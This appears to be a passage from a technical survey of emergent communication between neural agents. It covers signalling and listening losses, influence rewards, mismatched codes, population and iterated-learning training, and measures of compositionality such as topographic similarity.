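For the listener, they run its network a second time with zeros in place of all messages and train this version to predict the listener's usual behaviour. If π(a) is the probability of an action with the messages and π₀(a) the prediction without them, then

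listening loss = −Σ |π(a) − π₀(a)|

If a message makes the listener go left with probability 0.9, and the listener would otherwise go left or right equally often, the loss is −0.8.

The researchers ran each combination 50 times on the digit-adding game described earlier and on a task called Treasure Hunt. In Treasure Hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. The researchers counted a run as successful if its reward was above 0.2 in the digit game, where agents can reach 0.1 without communication. In Treasure Hunt the threshold was 13, the best result of 50 runs without communication.

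| Added losses | Digits: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

In the digit game, the signalling and listening losses each helped through their effect on the other agent. With the signalling loss, the amount the listener could gain by using the messages rose first, followed by the amount the speaker could gain. With the listening loss, the speaker's potential gain rose before the listener's.

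The Treasure Hunt protocols were often crude. In a typical run with both losses, the first agent went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. But the second agent did listen. When the researchers replaced the messages with a constant stream of the symbol for that tunnel, the second agent reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward the speaker for changing what others do. After agent k sends message m, its influence on agent j is

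influence = KL[p(aⱼ | m) ‖ p(aⱼ)]

Here p(aⱼ) is the average of agent j's action probabilities over all the messages agent k could have sent in that situation. Suppose agent j goes left with probability 0.9 after message A and 0.1 after message B, and agent k sends each message half the time. The average probability of going left is 0.5, and agent k earns an influence reward of 0.37 for either message. If agent j ignores messages, the reward is zero.

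The agents played two games in which they collect apples for themselves but do better as a group if they cooperate. In Cleanup, for instance, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In a first experiment, the agents had no symbols to send and earned the influence reward for their movements. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when going after an apple, so its movements showed a neighbour that there was an apple outside the neighbour's field of view.

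In a second experiment, the agents had separate outputs for actions and symbols. The game reward alone trained the actions, while the influence reward also helped train the symbols. These agents learned faster and collected more apples for most of training than agents whose symbols were trained only on the game reward. In Cleanup, the best setting used no game reward to train the symbols.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence gained in this way must be useful, because a listener rewarded only for collecting apples has no reason to act on worthless messages. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game. These correlations come from 100 combinations of settings and random starts, so they could partly arise because some settings produce agents that are better at everything.

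The evidence from the messages is weaker. The influence agents scored higher on speaker consistency, but their symbol and action outputs shared layers, a design that also misled researchers in the matrix games. Messages were clearly related to the listeners' next actions only at steps with above-average influence, fewer than 10% of all steps. Because these steps were selected for how much messages changed actions, such a relationship was likely from the start.

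With the influence reward, Eccles and colleagues got no successful runs out of 50 in the digit game and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. They point out that the message that most influences a given listener may be unrelated to what the speaker sees. A speaker could earn the reward by sending the same symbol every time, as long as that symbol strongly changes the listener's behavior. And if the listener ignores all messages at first, there is no influence to reward.

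### Success with opposite codes

Agents can win every round while interpreting the same symbol in opposite ways. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) puts two agents in separate rooms, where they take turns as speaker and listener. The speaker sees a red or a green state and sends a symbol. The listener, which can't see the colour, opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but the agents don't know which. The speaker never sees what the listener did, so the two share only the symbol and the reward.

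Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. The agents could settle on these habits:

| | Sends on red | Sends on green | Opens on | Closes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | A | B | B | A |
| Second agent | B | A | A | B |

If the first agent sees red, it sends A, and the second agent correctly opens the switch. The other three cases work too. But if the first agent received its own A, it would close the switch. Peters and colleagues call this kind of language use asymmetric, and suggest that such agents use separate codes rather than share a language.

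In 1,000 runs, pairs learned to earn the full reward, but the listener responded to the symbol as the speaker would have in only 49% of rounds, as one would expect by chance. The agents are simple tables, not neural networks, and each keeps separate records for speaking and listening, so a pair learns one code for each direction. Each code has two perfect versions, and the reward does not require the agents to use the same version in both directions.

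The mismatch reduced the reward when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the three agents earned an average of only 80% of the maximum. Given the habits in the table, a newcomer that hears A would have to open the switch for one partner and close it for the other, but it has only one record for A.

Groups of three agents that all played with each other from the start reached 99% of the maximum, and their interpretations matched in 98% of rounds. The second agent has to understand both the first and the third, so those two must send the same symbols for the same colours. The first agent also has to understand the third, so it must interpret symbols the way it sends them itself.

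Having more agents does not by itself make their codes match. When two of the three agents never played together, interpretations matched in only 50% of rounds, although the reward was again close to the maximum. When four agents were split into two groups and played only with agents from the other group, they also ended up with mismatched codes about half the time.

The agents in Mordatch and Abbeel's world can't diverge in this way because they all use the same weights for sending and receiving. Kondylidis and colleagues focus more on mixed groups of people and machines, whose members perceive the world very differently and share no weights. If a person and a machine work well together, that alone doesn't show that they understand their signals in the same way.

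## Pairs, populations and generations of agents

Most of the speakers and listeners described so far trained with a single partner. Each agent adapts to the other's habits, which researchers call co-adaptation, and they earn no extra reward for habits that other agents could learn. Agents trained this way can fail with new partners, as in the coin game, where pairs learned opposite codes.

A pair can also settle on a code that fails with new inputs. Suppose the speaker sends AC for a red cup, AD for a red shoe and BC for a blue cup, and training includes no other objects. When a blue shoe appears, the speaker sends BD. A listener that has linked A and B to colours and C and D to shapes can interpret this, but one that has memorised the three whole messages has to guess, although it scored just as well in training.

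### Two parts of the loss

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separated the two things a pair has to achieve in a reconstruction game. The speaker's messages must distinguish the objects, and the listener must interpret them correctly. Let p(x) be the probability of object x, π(m | x) the probability that the speaker sends message m for it, and ρ(x | m) the probability the listener then gives to x. For any speaker, Bayes' rule gives the best possible listener:

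ρ\*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′)

The pair's average loss splits exactly into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average KL[ρ\*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m)]

The information part, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the best listener. It is zero if every message stands for one object. The co-adaptation part measures how far the actual listener is from the best one. Suppose the speaker sends A for both red and green, which are equally common. The best listener gives each a probability of ½, so the information part is 0.69. If the actual listener gives red 0.9 and green 0.1, its average loss after A is 1.20, so the co-adaptation part is 0.51. The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation part. The speaker can reduce both, because it can also learn to send messages the listener already interprets correctly.

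To measure the parts, Rita and colleagues froze both agents and trained a fresh listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The fresh listener's loss estimates the information part, and the original listener's extra loss estimates the co-adaptation part. The objects had six attributes with ten values each, and the agents trained on only 4,000 of the million combinations. The information part soon fell to almost zero for both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation part kept falling for familiar objects but rose for new ones. The speaker was sending distinct messages for new objects, but the original listener couldn't interpret them.

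Removing co-adaptation from the speaker's loss altogether reduced accuracy on new objects by 15 points. The speaker benefits from being trained to produce messages the listener can interpret, but this training puts little pressure on the speaker once the listener has memorised the training messages.

The researchers therefore limited how much the listener could memorise. After every update of the speaker, they restarted the listener from random weights and trained it for a set number of steps, or until it stopped improving on separate validation objects. They also tried remedies that needed less computation and used an ordinary listener, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The table shows how many attributes of new objects a fresh listener got right after learning from each speaker's messages. It also shows topographic similarity, the correlation between how different objects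 are and how different their messages are.

| Listener during training | Attributes correct | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously | 58% | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with weight decay | 72% | 0.25 |
| Continuously, with weight decay and no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 |
| Restarted, stopped by validation | 95% | 0.39 |
| Restarted, best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

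Since a fresh listener produced all these scores, the improvement must come from the speaker's messages. If errors on the six attributes were independent, raising accuracy per attribute from 58% to 95% would raise accuracy on whole objects from 4% to 74%. Accuracy was low with fewer than 50 training steps per restart, and accuracy on new objects collapsed with more than 250. Similar restraints on the speaker brought no comparable gains.

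In discrimination games with photographs, stopping the listener early helped more when the agents had less training data. It raised accuracy on new faces from 94% to 97% with the full training set, and from 39% to 69% with a hundredth of it. On photographs, though, the gain in accuracy did not come with higher topographic similarity.

### Replacing the listener

Restarting the listener after every update takes a lot of computation. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) instead replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, so the speaker worked with 50 listeners over 300,000 steps. The speaker described 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, in two-symbol messages drawn from a vocabulary of eight symbols. The listener chose from five candidates.

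Li and Bowling hypothesized that a speaker that has to teach its code repeatedly will come to prefer one that is easy to teach. They first confirmed that regular codes are easier to teach. New listeners learned a code with one symbol for colour and one for shape much faster than codes that shuffled the same messages among the objects.

Pairs eventually won about 97% of games whether or not the listener was replaced. The topographic similarity of the code rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 in pairs that stayed together. New listeners also learned the code faster. Codes from pairs that stayed together became harder to teach as training went on, as one would expect if the partners were adapting to each other's peculiarities. These averages come from 1,000 runs, so the difference is reliable, but 0.59 is still far from the 1.0 of a perfectly regular code.

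Li and Bowling found that a mixed group of listeners, some experienced and some new, worked worse, although they had expected it to work even better. Topographic similarity stayed around 0.56 when ten listeners were replaced one at a time, but reached 0.59 again when all ten were replaced at once.

The likely reason is the entropy bonus. When the only listener is new, success drops to 20%, the level of guessing. The speaker then gets little reward for using its old code, so the bonus pushes it to try other messages, and it settles on a new code with the new listener. When one listener in ten is new, success drops only to about 82%, and the speaker has little reason to change. The speaker's entropy spiked in exactly the conditions where the code improved. With half the bonus, replacing the listener no longer had a detectable effect. Replacement therefore seems to work by disrupting the old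 code, and a speaker that chooses its symbols with little randomness may not benefit.

### Teaching the next generation

In these experiments the speaker stayed, and with it whatever was irregular in its code. In iterated learning, which researchers first used to study how human language evolves, new speakers have to learn the code from old ones. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted it to neural agents. Each generation goes through these steps:

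1. Both agents start again from random weights.
2. The new speaker learns from the previous speaker's messages. It receives pairs of objects and messages, and a cross-entropy loss trains it to produce the same symbols, but only for a limited number of rounds.
3. The new listener plays with this speaker and learns from rewards, while the speaker stays fixed.
4. Both agents play the discrimination game and learn by REINFORCE.
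5. The speaker produces messages for all the objects, and these become the lessons for the next generation.

As in Lewis's games, every perfect code earns the same reward, and most perfect codes are irregular. With two colours, two shapes and two-symbol messages made from a and b, there are 256 possible codes. Only 24 of them give every object its own message, and only eight of those are regular, using one position for colour and the other for shape. With 64 objects and 64 messages, as in the main setting of Ren and colleagues, roughly 10^89 codes work perfectly, and about 3 billion of those are fully regular.

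Limited teaching favours the regular ones because what a network learns about one object also changes its behaviour towards similar objects. Take these two codes:

| | Blue box | Red box | Blue circle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | aa | ba | ab | bb |
| Irregular | ba | aa | ab | bb |

Suppose the new speaker learns that the message for the blue circle is "ab". This makes it more likely to start its message for the blue box with "a", since both objects are blue. That is correct in the regular code, so the speaker has already learned part of the message for the blue box, but in the irregular code later lessons have to correct it. If teaching stops early, the speaker has learned the regular parts of the code but not all the exceptions. It replaces the missing exceptions with messages that follow the pattern, and passes these on. Withholding some objects would have a similar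 effect. In the regular code, a learner that has seen every message except the one for the red box can work it out by combining the symbols for red and box.

The result therefore depends heavily on the amount of teaching. After 80 generations, topographic similarity was 0.20 with 100 rounds of teaching per speaker, about 0.94 with 1,500 to 2,000 rounds, and 0.84 with 8,000. Agents that never restarted reached about 0.3. A new speaker learns almost nothing from too few rounds, and with too many it copies the exceptions as well. Each generation also has to play the game, because a code that uses the same message for everything would be even easier to learn than a regular one.

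To test the codes on new objects, Ren and colleagues left some of the 64 out of training and varied which agents restarted:

| Agents that restart | Success on 8 new objects | Success on 32 new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Listener | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Speaker | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Restarting only the listener, which resembles Li and Bowling's method, did not help with new objects here. Playing with an untrained listener also had opposite effects in the two experiments. It made the speaker's code less regular when Ren and colleagues skipped the listener's preparation in the third step, but more regular in Li and Bowling's experiment. Perhaps the untrained listener disrupted whatever code the speaker already had. Ren and colleagues' speaker had just learned an unusually regular code through limited teaching, while Li and Bowling's had a fairly irregular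 one.

The explanation also assumes that objects with shared properties look similar to the network. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) tested this with agents that had to communicate the number of objects of each of two kinds. Regular codes came to dominate when the input kept the two numbers in separate parts of a vector, and mostly regular codes emerged when the input was pictures. With a third input format, called a bag in the paper, iterated learning produced no regular code.

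### Larger groups

People who talk to many others have less use for habits that only one partner understands. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* describes an experiment in which Limor Raviv and colleagues had 150 people, in groups of different sizes, invent languages while playing a speaker-listener game. Larger groups developed simpler and more consistent languages. Researchers are still looking for this effect in neural agents. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) tests whether a single speaker's colour words cover more coherent ranges of colours when it talks to many listeners.

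In the running example, Chaabouni and colleagues trained groups of up to 50 speakers and 50 listeners. At every step they drew as many random pairs as there were speakers, and each pair played and learned separately. Every agent thus trained about once per step, as it would in a single pair. Training ten pairs as a group costs about as much as training ten pairs separately, so the researchers also compared the groups with the best of ten separate pairs. The table gives accuracy on new photographs with 1,024 candidates, and how much of it the agents lost when each received different random noise:

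| Training | Faces: accuracy | Faces: loss from noise | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, average | 89.0% | 37.9% | 96.1% | 18.9% |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.7% | 35.8% | 97.6% | 27.8% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 37.6% | 95.8% | 14.6% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 38.9% | 95.3% | 15.2% |
| 50 pairs, imitation | 92.8% | 32.7% | 96.7% | 12.9% |
| 50 pairs, imitation and voting | 93.1% | 32.4% | 96.9% | 12.8% |

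Groups coped better with noise than single pairs on ImageNet, but 50 pairs did no better than ten on any of the four measures. The best single pair on ImageNet had the highest accuracy but also lost the most accuracy under noise, so its agents had probably become too specialised in each other's exact inputs.

The last two rows show how Chaabouni and colleagues tried to make better use of the group. From time to time they drew a few speakers at random and picked the one with the best recent accuracy as the teacher. The others then learned to reproduce its messages through a cross-entropy loss. In testing, the researchers also let all the listeners vote by averaging their probabilities for each candidate. Imitation improved every score, while voting added little. Even with imitation, going from 10 to 50 pairs raised accuracy by only one point on faces and not at all on ImageNet.

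### Fast speakers and slow listeners

Human groups contain quick and slow learners, but the agents in a simulated group usually all learn in the same way. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* tests whether this difference explains the conflict. Its agents play a reconstruction game with 256 objects. After each round, each agent has a certain probability of updating its weights, so one that updates with probability 0.1 learns at a tenth of full speed.

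When speakers and listeners learned at the same speed, larger groups again had no advantage. Their codes were no more regular, and their accuracy on new objects was slightly lower. The researchers then varied the learning speeds in groups of two speakers and two listeners. When speakers learned much faster than listeners, the two speakers used more similar messages, the code became more regular and accuracy on new objects approached 100%. Fast listeners and slow speakers had the opposite effect. A fast listener can learn almost any code before the speaker's next update, so the speaker only needs to avoid ambiguity. With a slow listener, the speaker has to choose among messages the listener can already interpret.

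Finally, the researchers gave each agent its own randomly chosen speed, and group size now mattered. From 2 to 20 pairs, topographic similarity rose by 22% on average and varied half as much between runs. Larger groups are more likely to include very slow listeners, which may force speakers to use a simpler code. Differences in speed can therefore reproduce the trend seen in people. But the best groups of two, with well-chosen speeds, still had better codes than any of the larger groups, so this result doesn't give an engineer a reason to train 20 pairs.

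### Listeners that learn only one code

In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) found a more basic reason why random pairing achieves so little. If every listener plays with every speaker, the best listener understands all of them. The speakers then don't need to agree, as long as no two of them use the same message for different objects. In the running example, 50 speakers could each have a private message for each of 1.4 million photographs and still use less than a thousandth of a percent of the possible messages. Michel and colleagues show that, once training has settled, such a group maximises the same kind of objective whatever its size.

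One remedy is to prevent listeners from learning several codes. Each agent has a speaker and a listener. The listener trains only on messages from its own speaker, but the speaker also earns rewards from other agents' listeners. If a speaker has a private message for the red cup, a neighbour's listener won't learn it, so the speaker has to move towards the message that the neighbour's own speaker uses.

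To test this, the researchers placed 20 agents in a ring, where each trained only with its immediate neighbours. The new partners in the table are agents from elsewhere in the ring:

| Training | ImageNet: neighbours | ImageNet: new partners | Attribute lists: neighbours | Attribute lists: new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Listeners learn one code | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 40.4% |

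On ImageNet, even the most distant agents understood each other about 95% of the time, but two unacquainted speakers' messages for the same photograph had an average similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical. Messages with ten positions can apparently differ a good deal and still be understood. On attribute lists, success with new partners varied widely from pair to pair.

In groups where everyone could meet, this method also restored the effect of group size. With ordinary training, topographic similarity was about 0.30 for both 3 and 20 pairs. With the new method, groups of 20 scored about 0.10 higher than groups of five. Giving listeners even a 10% chance of learning from other speakers lowered topographic similarity, and it kept falling as the chance increased. This is good evidence that flexible listeners had been hiding the effect of group size.

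### Agents that both speak and listen

The speaking and listening halves of these agents still have separate weights, whereas a person uses much of the same knowledge to say a word and to understand it. In the three-agent groups of Kondylidis and colleagues, every agent took both roles, and when a fourth joined later, the group returned to nearly perfect play. Those agents were small tables rather than neural networks. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) uses neural agents that speak and listen with the same weights. The agents exchange symbols and learn whether a round succeeded, but they share no gradients or internal representations with each other.

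Each agent has one small network f that turns an object e into 64 numbers and another, g, that does the same for a symbol w. Their match is

sim(e, w) = f(e) · g(w) / √64

As a listener, the agent applies a softmax to the matches between the symbol and all the candidates, then picks the best. As a speaker, it also sees all the candidates, and it scores every symbol by how well it separates the target t from the distractors:

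score(w) = sim(t, w) − log Σ exp(sim(d, w))

where the sum runs over the distractors d. A softmax with a temperature of 0.1 turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the target is a red cup next to a blue cup and a red shoe:

| Symbol | Match with red cup | Match with blue cup | Match with red shoe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.05 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

Symbol A matches the target better than B does, but it matches the shoe equally well, so the speaker sends B more than 99.9% of the time. As with the obverter, the speaker chooses symbols by how it would understand them as a listener. Each symbol's score is the logarithm of the odds that the speaker would give the target after receiving that symbol.

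After every round, the two agents update their weights separately, using three losses. Here R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, π is an agent's probability of sending a symbol, and P is the listener's probability for a candidate:

speaking loss = −R log π(w)

prediction loss = −log P(t | w)

imitation loss = −log π(w), computed with the listener's own π

The speaker trains on the speaking loss, which is REINFORCE without a baseline, so it learns only from successes. The listener finds out which object was the target and trains on the prediction loss plus 0.2 times the imitation loss. Imitation makes the listener more likely to send the same symbol when it describes that target itself.

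Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of ten agents with 100 symbols on sets of three colours, everyday objects with one distractor, celebrity faces with nine distractors, and everyday scenes with nine distractors. They compared the full method with agents that didn't imitate and with groups in which half the agents only spoke and half only listened. Shared usage is the probability that two random agents send the same symbol for the same target and distractors. After two million rounds, the results were:

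| Images | Full method: success | Full method: shared usage | No imitation: success | No imitation: shared usage | Separate roles: success | Separate roles: shared usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 99.1% | 93.2% | 99.5% | 76.5% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Objects | 99.6% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 53.8% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Faces | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.6% | 68.4% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Scenes | 96.5% | 81.9% | 97.9% | 66.5% | 82.6% | 10.1% |

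Groups with separate roles won most of their games with almost no common code, as Michel and colleagues' analysis predicts. Adding imitation to these groups raised shared usage on faces to only 18.9%, so imitation doesn't explain the difference. When an agent uses the same weights in both roles, learning to understand a symbol also affects when it sends that symbol.

Agents can use symbols in much the same way without using them as names. In the games with everyday objects, about four symbols made up 95% of all messages, although the collection has some 25,000 photographs. The speaker saw the single distractor alongside the target, so a few ways of comparing the two may have been enough, as they were for the two-symbol speaker in the 2016 experiment.

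Shared usage on these objects also stayed at 91 to 92% in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with equal training per agent, while success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. A very large group can therefore agree on a code. The experiment couldn't test whether larger groups of agents develop more regular codes, as larger groups of people do, because every message was a single symbol.

In a last experiment, a newcomer learned to understand groups of 100 agents that already named colours with 95% success. It needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach 95% if the group had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 if imitation had the same weight as prediction. Groups trained with more imitation use fewer symbols and use them more consistently, so a newcomer has less to learn. With faces instead of colours, raising the weight of imitation from 0.2 to 1 increased shared usage from 82.7% to 87.3%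 but cut success from 97.4% to 89.3%.

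## Whether messages have parts with meanings

Researchers who replaced listeners or trained new generations of agents hoped the agents would develop protocols with reusable parts. A protocol is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Anyone who knows the words "blue" and "shoe" can understand "blue shoe" the first time they hear it. In a holistic protocol, each message names a whole object and its symbols have no meaning on their own, just as the "s" in "shoe" doesn't stand for any feature of shoes. Many protocols fall somewhere in between.

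### Scoring a code with four messages

Suppose the objects come in two colours and two shapes, and the agents use these messages:

- red cup: ac
- red shoe: ad
- blue cup: bc
- blue shoe: bd

Each symbol has one meaning. To compute the topographic similarity, take every pair of objects and count the attributes in which they differ. Then count the edits that turn one object's message into the other's, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes a symbol. The score is the correlation between the two lists of counts. The last column shows what happens if the blue cup and the blue shoe swap messages:

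| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, original code | Edits, swapped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup, red shoe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cup, blue cup | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cup, blue shoe | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red shoe, blue cup | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red shoe, blue shoe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue cup, blue shoe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original code scores 1. After the swap, the code scores −0.5, although the agents can still win every round. Of the 24 ways to assign these messages to the objects, the eight regular ones score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so a random assignment scores 0 on average.

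The swapped code still follows a rule. Its first symbol gives the colour, as before. Its second gives the shape, but c means "cup" after a and "shoe" after b. Neither this rule nor even the perfectly regular colour symbols raise the code's topographic similarity.

*Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a review of the field, describes several other measures. Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message encodes a single attribute. For each position, it takes the information the symbol carries about the attribute it is most informative about, subtracts the information it carries about the second most, and divides by the symbol's entropy. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement does the same with the number of times each symbol occurs, regardless of position. Context independence finds the symbol most closely tied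 to each concept, such as "red". It multiplies the probability of the symbol given the concept by the probability of the concept given the symbol, then averages the products over all concepts.

A third code shows how much these measures can disagree. It is the original code with one message reversed, so that the red shoe is "da" instead of "ad":

| Measure | Original code | Two messages swapped | One message reversed |
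|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |

In the third code every symbol still has a single meaning, and only the word order varies. Human languages also vary in word order, and they have synonyms and words with several meanings. All three can lower topographic similarity. Bailey and colleagues cite Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), who tested several measures on artificial languages. Only one, tree reconstruction error, distinguished every kind of compositional language from the non-compositional ones. It fits an explicitly compositional rule to the messages and measures how far the rule's output is from the actual messages. But researchers can use it only if they know which concepts the agents are talking about and how those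 concepts combine.

### The argument from new combinations

Researchers often treat success with new objects as evidence of compositionality. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The agents meet combinations that never came up in training, such as a blue shoe.
2. They have had no chance to agree on a message for the blue shoe as a whole.
3. The speaker therefore has to build its message, and the listener has to interpret it, from what they learned about other objects.
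4. They can do this only if the parts of messages have stable meanings.
5. So agents that succeed with new combinations have a compositional protocol.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how the experimenter sets up training, because agents can do without structure if training covers every object. The next two premises are hard to dispute, but the fourth is doubtful. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, each numbered from 0 to 2. The first symbol in a message gives the colour, and the second gives the sum of the colour and shape numbers, starting again at 0 after 2. No symbol stands for a shape, yet two agents that had both learned to do the sum could handle every new combination.

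Neural agents might not learn such a rule, however. Gilberti and colleagues built artificial languages and trained listeners on them. When the parts of a message stood side by side, listeners learned the language in about five passes through the data. In another language, the parts overlapped completely and their characters were added together, much as in the example. Listeners had not learned this language after 100 passes, and its topographic similarity was 0.00, the same as for random messages. The fourth premise is not true of every possible rule, but it may hold for many of the rules that a small recurrent network can learn.

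The agents also won't necessarily develop structured messages just because they will need them later. Their training reward depends only on familiar objects, so being able to describe a new one, such as a blue shoe, doesn't increase it.

### Small vocabularies and short memories

Agents can easily develop a protocol that lacks structure, as in a 2017 experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues that Bailey and colleagues describe. One agent saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. Another agent asked about it over several rounds, and both sent a single symbol at a time. When the answering agent had enough symbols to give each of the 64 objects its own, it overfitted to the training objects and usually failed on new combinations.

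The researchers then cut its vocabulary to 12, one symbol for each colour, shape and style. The agent remembered what it had already sent and gave the same symbol different meanings in different rounds. Two rounds with 12 symbols allow 144 sequences, more than enough to name every object separately. Each symbol came to stand for one attribute only when the researchers both kept the vocabulary small and erased the agent's memory after every round. The agents then handled most new combinations.

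Limits on messages can also be too tight for a compositional code. Suppose there are five colours and five shapes, and messages use only 0 and 1. A holistic code needs five positions, which allow 32 messages for the 25 objects. A compositional code with separate positions for colour and shape needs three for each, or six in total, so five positions are too few. Cinjon Resnick and colleagues made this point in 2020, according to Bailey and colleagues. They also expected that very large networks would memorise the objects and so never develop structure. They found a minimum network size for compositional codes to emerge, but no maximum.

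The evidence is mixed on whether limiting vocabulary helps agents combine symbols. Mordatch and Abbeel credited their reward for reusing popular symbols with helping their agents do so. The penalty in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* also encouraged reuse, but it made agents worse at describing new combinations of shape and colour. Bailey and colleagues point out that this penalty also shortened messages, while Mordatch and Abbeel's reward did not. This would fit Denamganaï and Walker's finding that longer messages help with new combinations while larger vocabularies hurt.

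### Attributes and pixels

In the game with everyday concepts described by lists of attributes, Lazaridou and colleagues tested agents on several kinds of new object. With messages of up to ten symbols and a 20% chance of guessing right, the success rates were:

| Objects | Success |
|---|---|
| Concepts from training | 98.5% |
| New concepts, such as a mouse | 81.6% |
| Mixtures in which common attributes stay common | 47.0% |
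| Mixtures of attributes drawn with equal probability | 42.6% |

A mixture might be square, red, furry and metallic. If the agents had a symbol for each attribute, such an object should be no harder to describe than a mouse. But they seem to have relied on categories instead. For example, the messages for 32% of mammals began with the same two symbols, and the messages for 36% of vehicles began with another two. A symbol for "mammal" works well for a mouse, because furry things usually have tails and legs too, but it is little help with a furry metal square.

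Topographic similarity was 0.26 in this setting, and 0.13 when messages had at most two symbols. These modest scores don't show that communication created the structure. Untrained agents with random weights also gave similar objects somewhat similar messages, because networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs.

Lazaridou and colleagues then trained agents from raw pixels, with no pretrained visual network. The pictures showed a single object in one of eight colours and five shapes, at varying positions on floors of different colours. In some games the two agents saw the object in different places, so its position was no longer a clue:

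| Candidates | Object's position | Colours | Distinct messages | Success on new pictures | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Same for both | 8 | 1,068 | 93.6% | 0.13 |
| 2 | Same for both | 8 | 13 | 93.4% | 0.006 |
| 2 | Different | 8 | 8 | 85.7% | 0.07 |
| 2 | Different | 5, balanced | 5 | 89.9% | 0.06 |

In the first game, the start of the message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. In the last game, each of the five messages stood for one colour, regardless of the object's shape. With five equally common colours and one distractor, naming the colour is enough to win 90% of games, which is almost exactly what the agents achieved. To win the remaining 10%, they would have had to work out how to name a second attribute and combine it with the first.

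Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that structure is more likely to emerge when the input is already structured. The scores are consistent with this, but they come from games with different objects and numbers of candidates. The measure also favours attribute lists, because it compares the messages with the experimenter's list of properties. Agents that learn from pixels, unlike those given attribute lists, have to discover properties for themselves and may pick out different ones.

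### Success without measurable structure

In 2020, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and others tested whether the structure of a code is linked to generalisation. Some of their agents communicated successfully about new combinations even though their codes scored low on topographic similarity and both kinds of disentanglement. However, new agents learned compositional codes faster.

The scores may be low because the codes had a kind of structure that the measures miss, like the swapped code above, or because the task did not require structure. Korbak and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. One of their artificial languages, in which the symbols had no separate meanings, was no harder to learn than an ordinary compositional language, and agents generalised from it equally well.

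Auersperger and Pecina (2022) found settings in which agents needed a compositional code to handle new combinations but sometimes failed even with one. The listener also has to use the code's structure, and topographic similarity measures only the structure of the speaker's messages.

In the running example, Chaabouni and colleagues found that topographic similarity poorly predicted how well agents generalised on natural photographs. They measured how different two photographs were by comparing their ResNet-50 features, because nobody has a complete list of the properties in a photograph. Bailey and colleagues suspect that this measure is part of the problem. Bouchacourt and Baroni showed that agents can develop embeddings that barely resemble their input features, and the messages may reflect those embeddings rather than the features.

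Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend comparing messages with the agents' own embeddings. However, training shapes the speaker's embeddings to produce its messages, so the embeddings and messages are likely to correlate to some extent whatever the messages describe. A high score would show that the code is orderly relative to the speaker's embeddings, but its parts might still mean nothing to a person.

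The link between topographic similarity and success on new objects also varies between simpler games. It was strong in Ren and colleagues' iterated-learning experiment, which used lists of attributes. In 2021, Hugh Perkins found that the two sometimes moved in opposite directions when generations of agents described pictures.

### Parts before wholes

To encourage structure in messages, *CtD* teaches agents the parts first. In the first step, the speaker sees several objects that share exactly one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, so the only useful thing to communicate is "blue". The speaker averages the objects' embeddings and sends the symbol whose codebook vector is closest to the average. In the second step, the agents use the learned codebook to describe objects by several properties at once.

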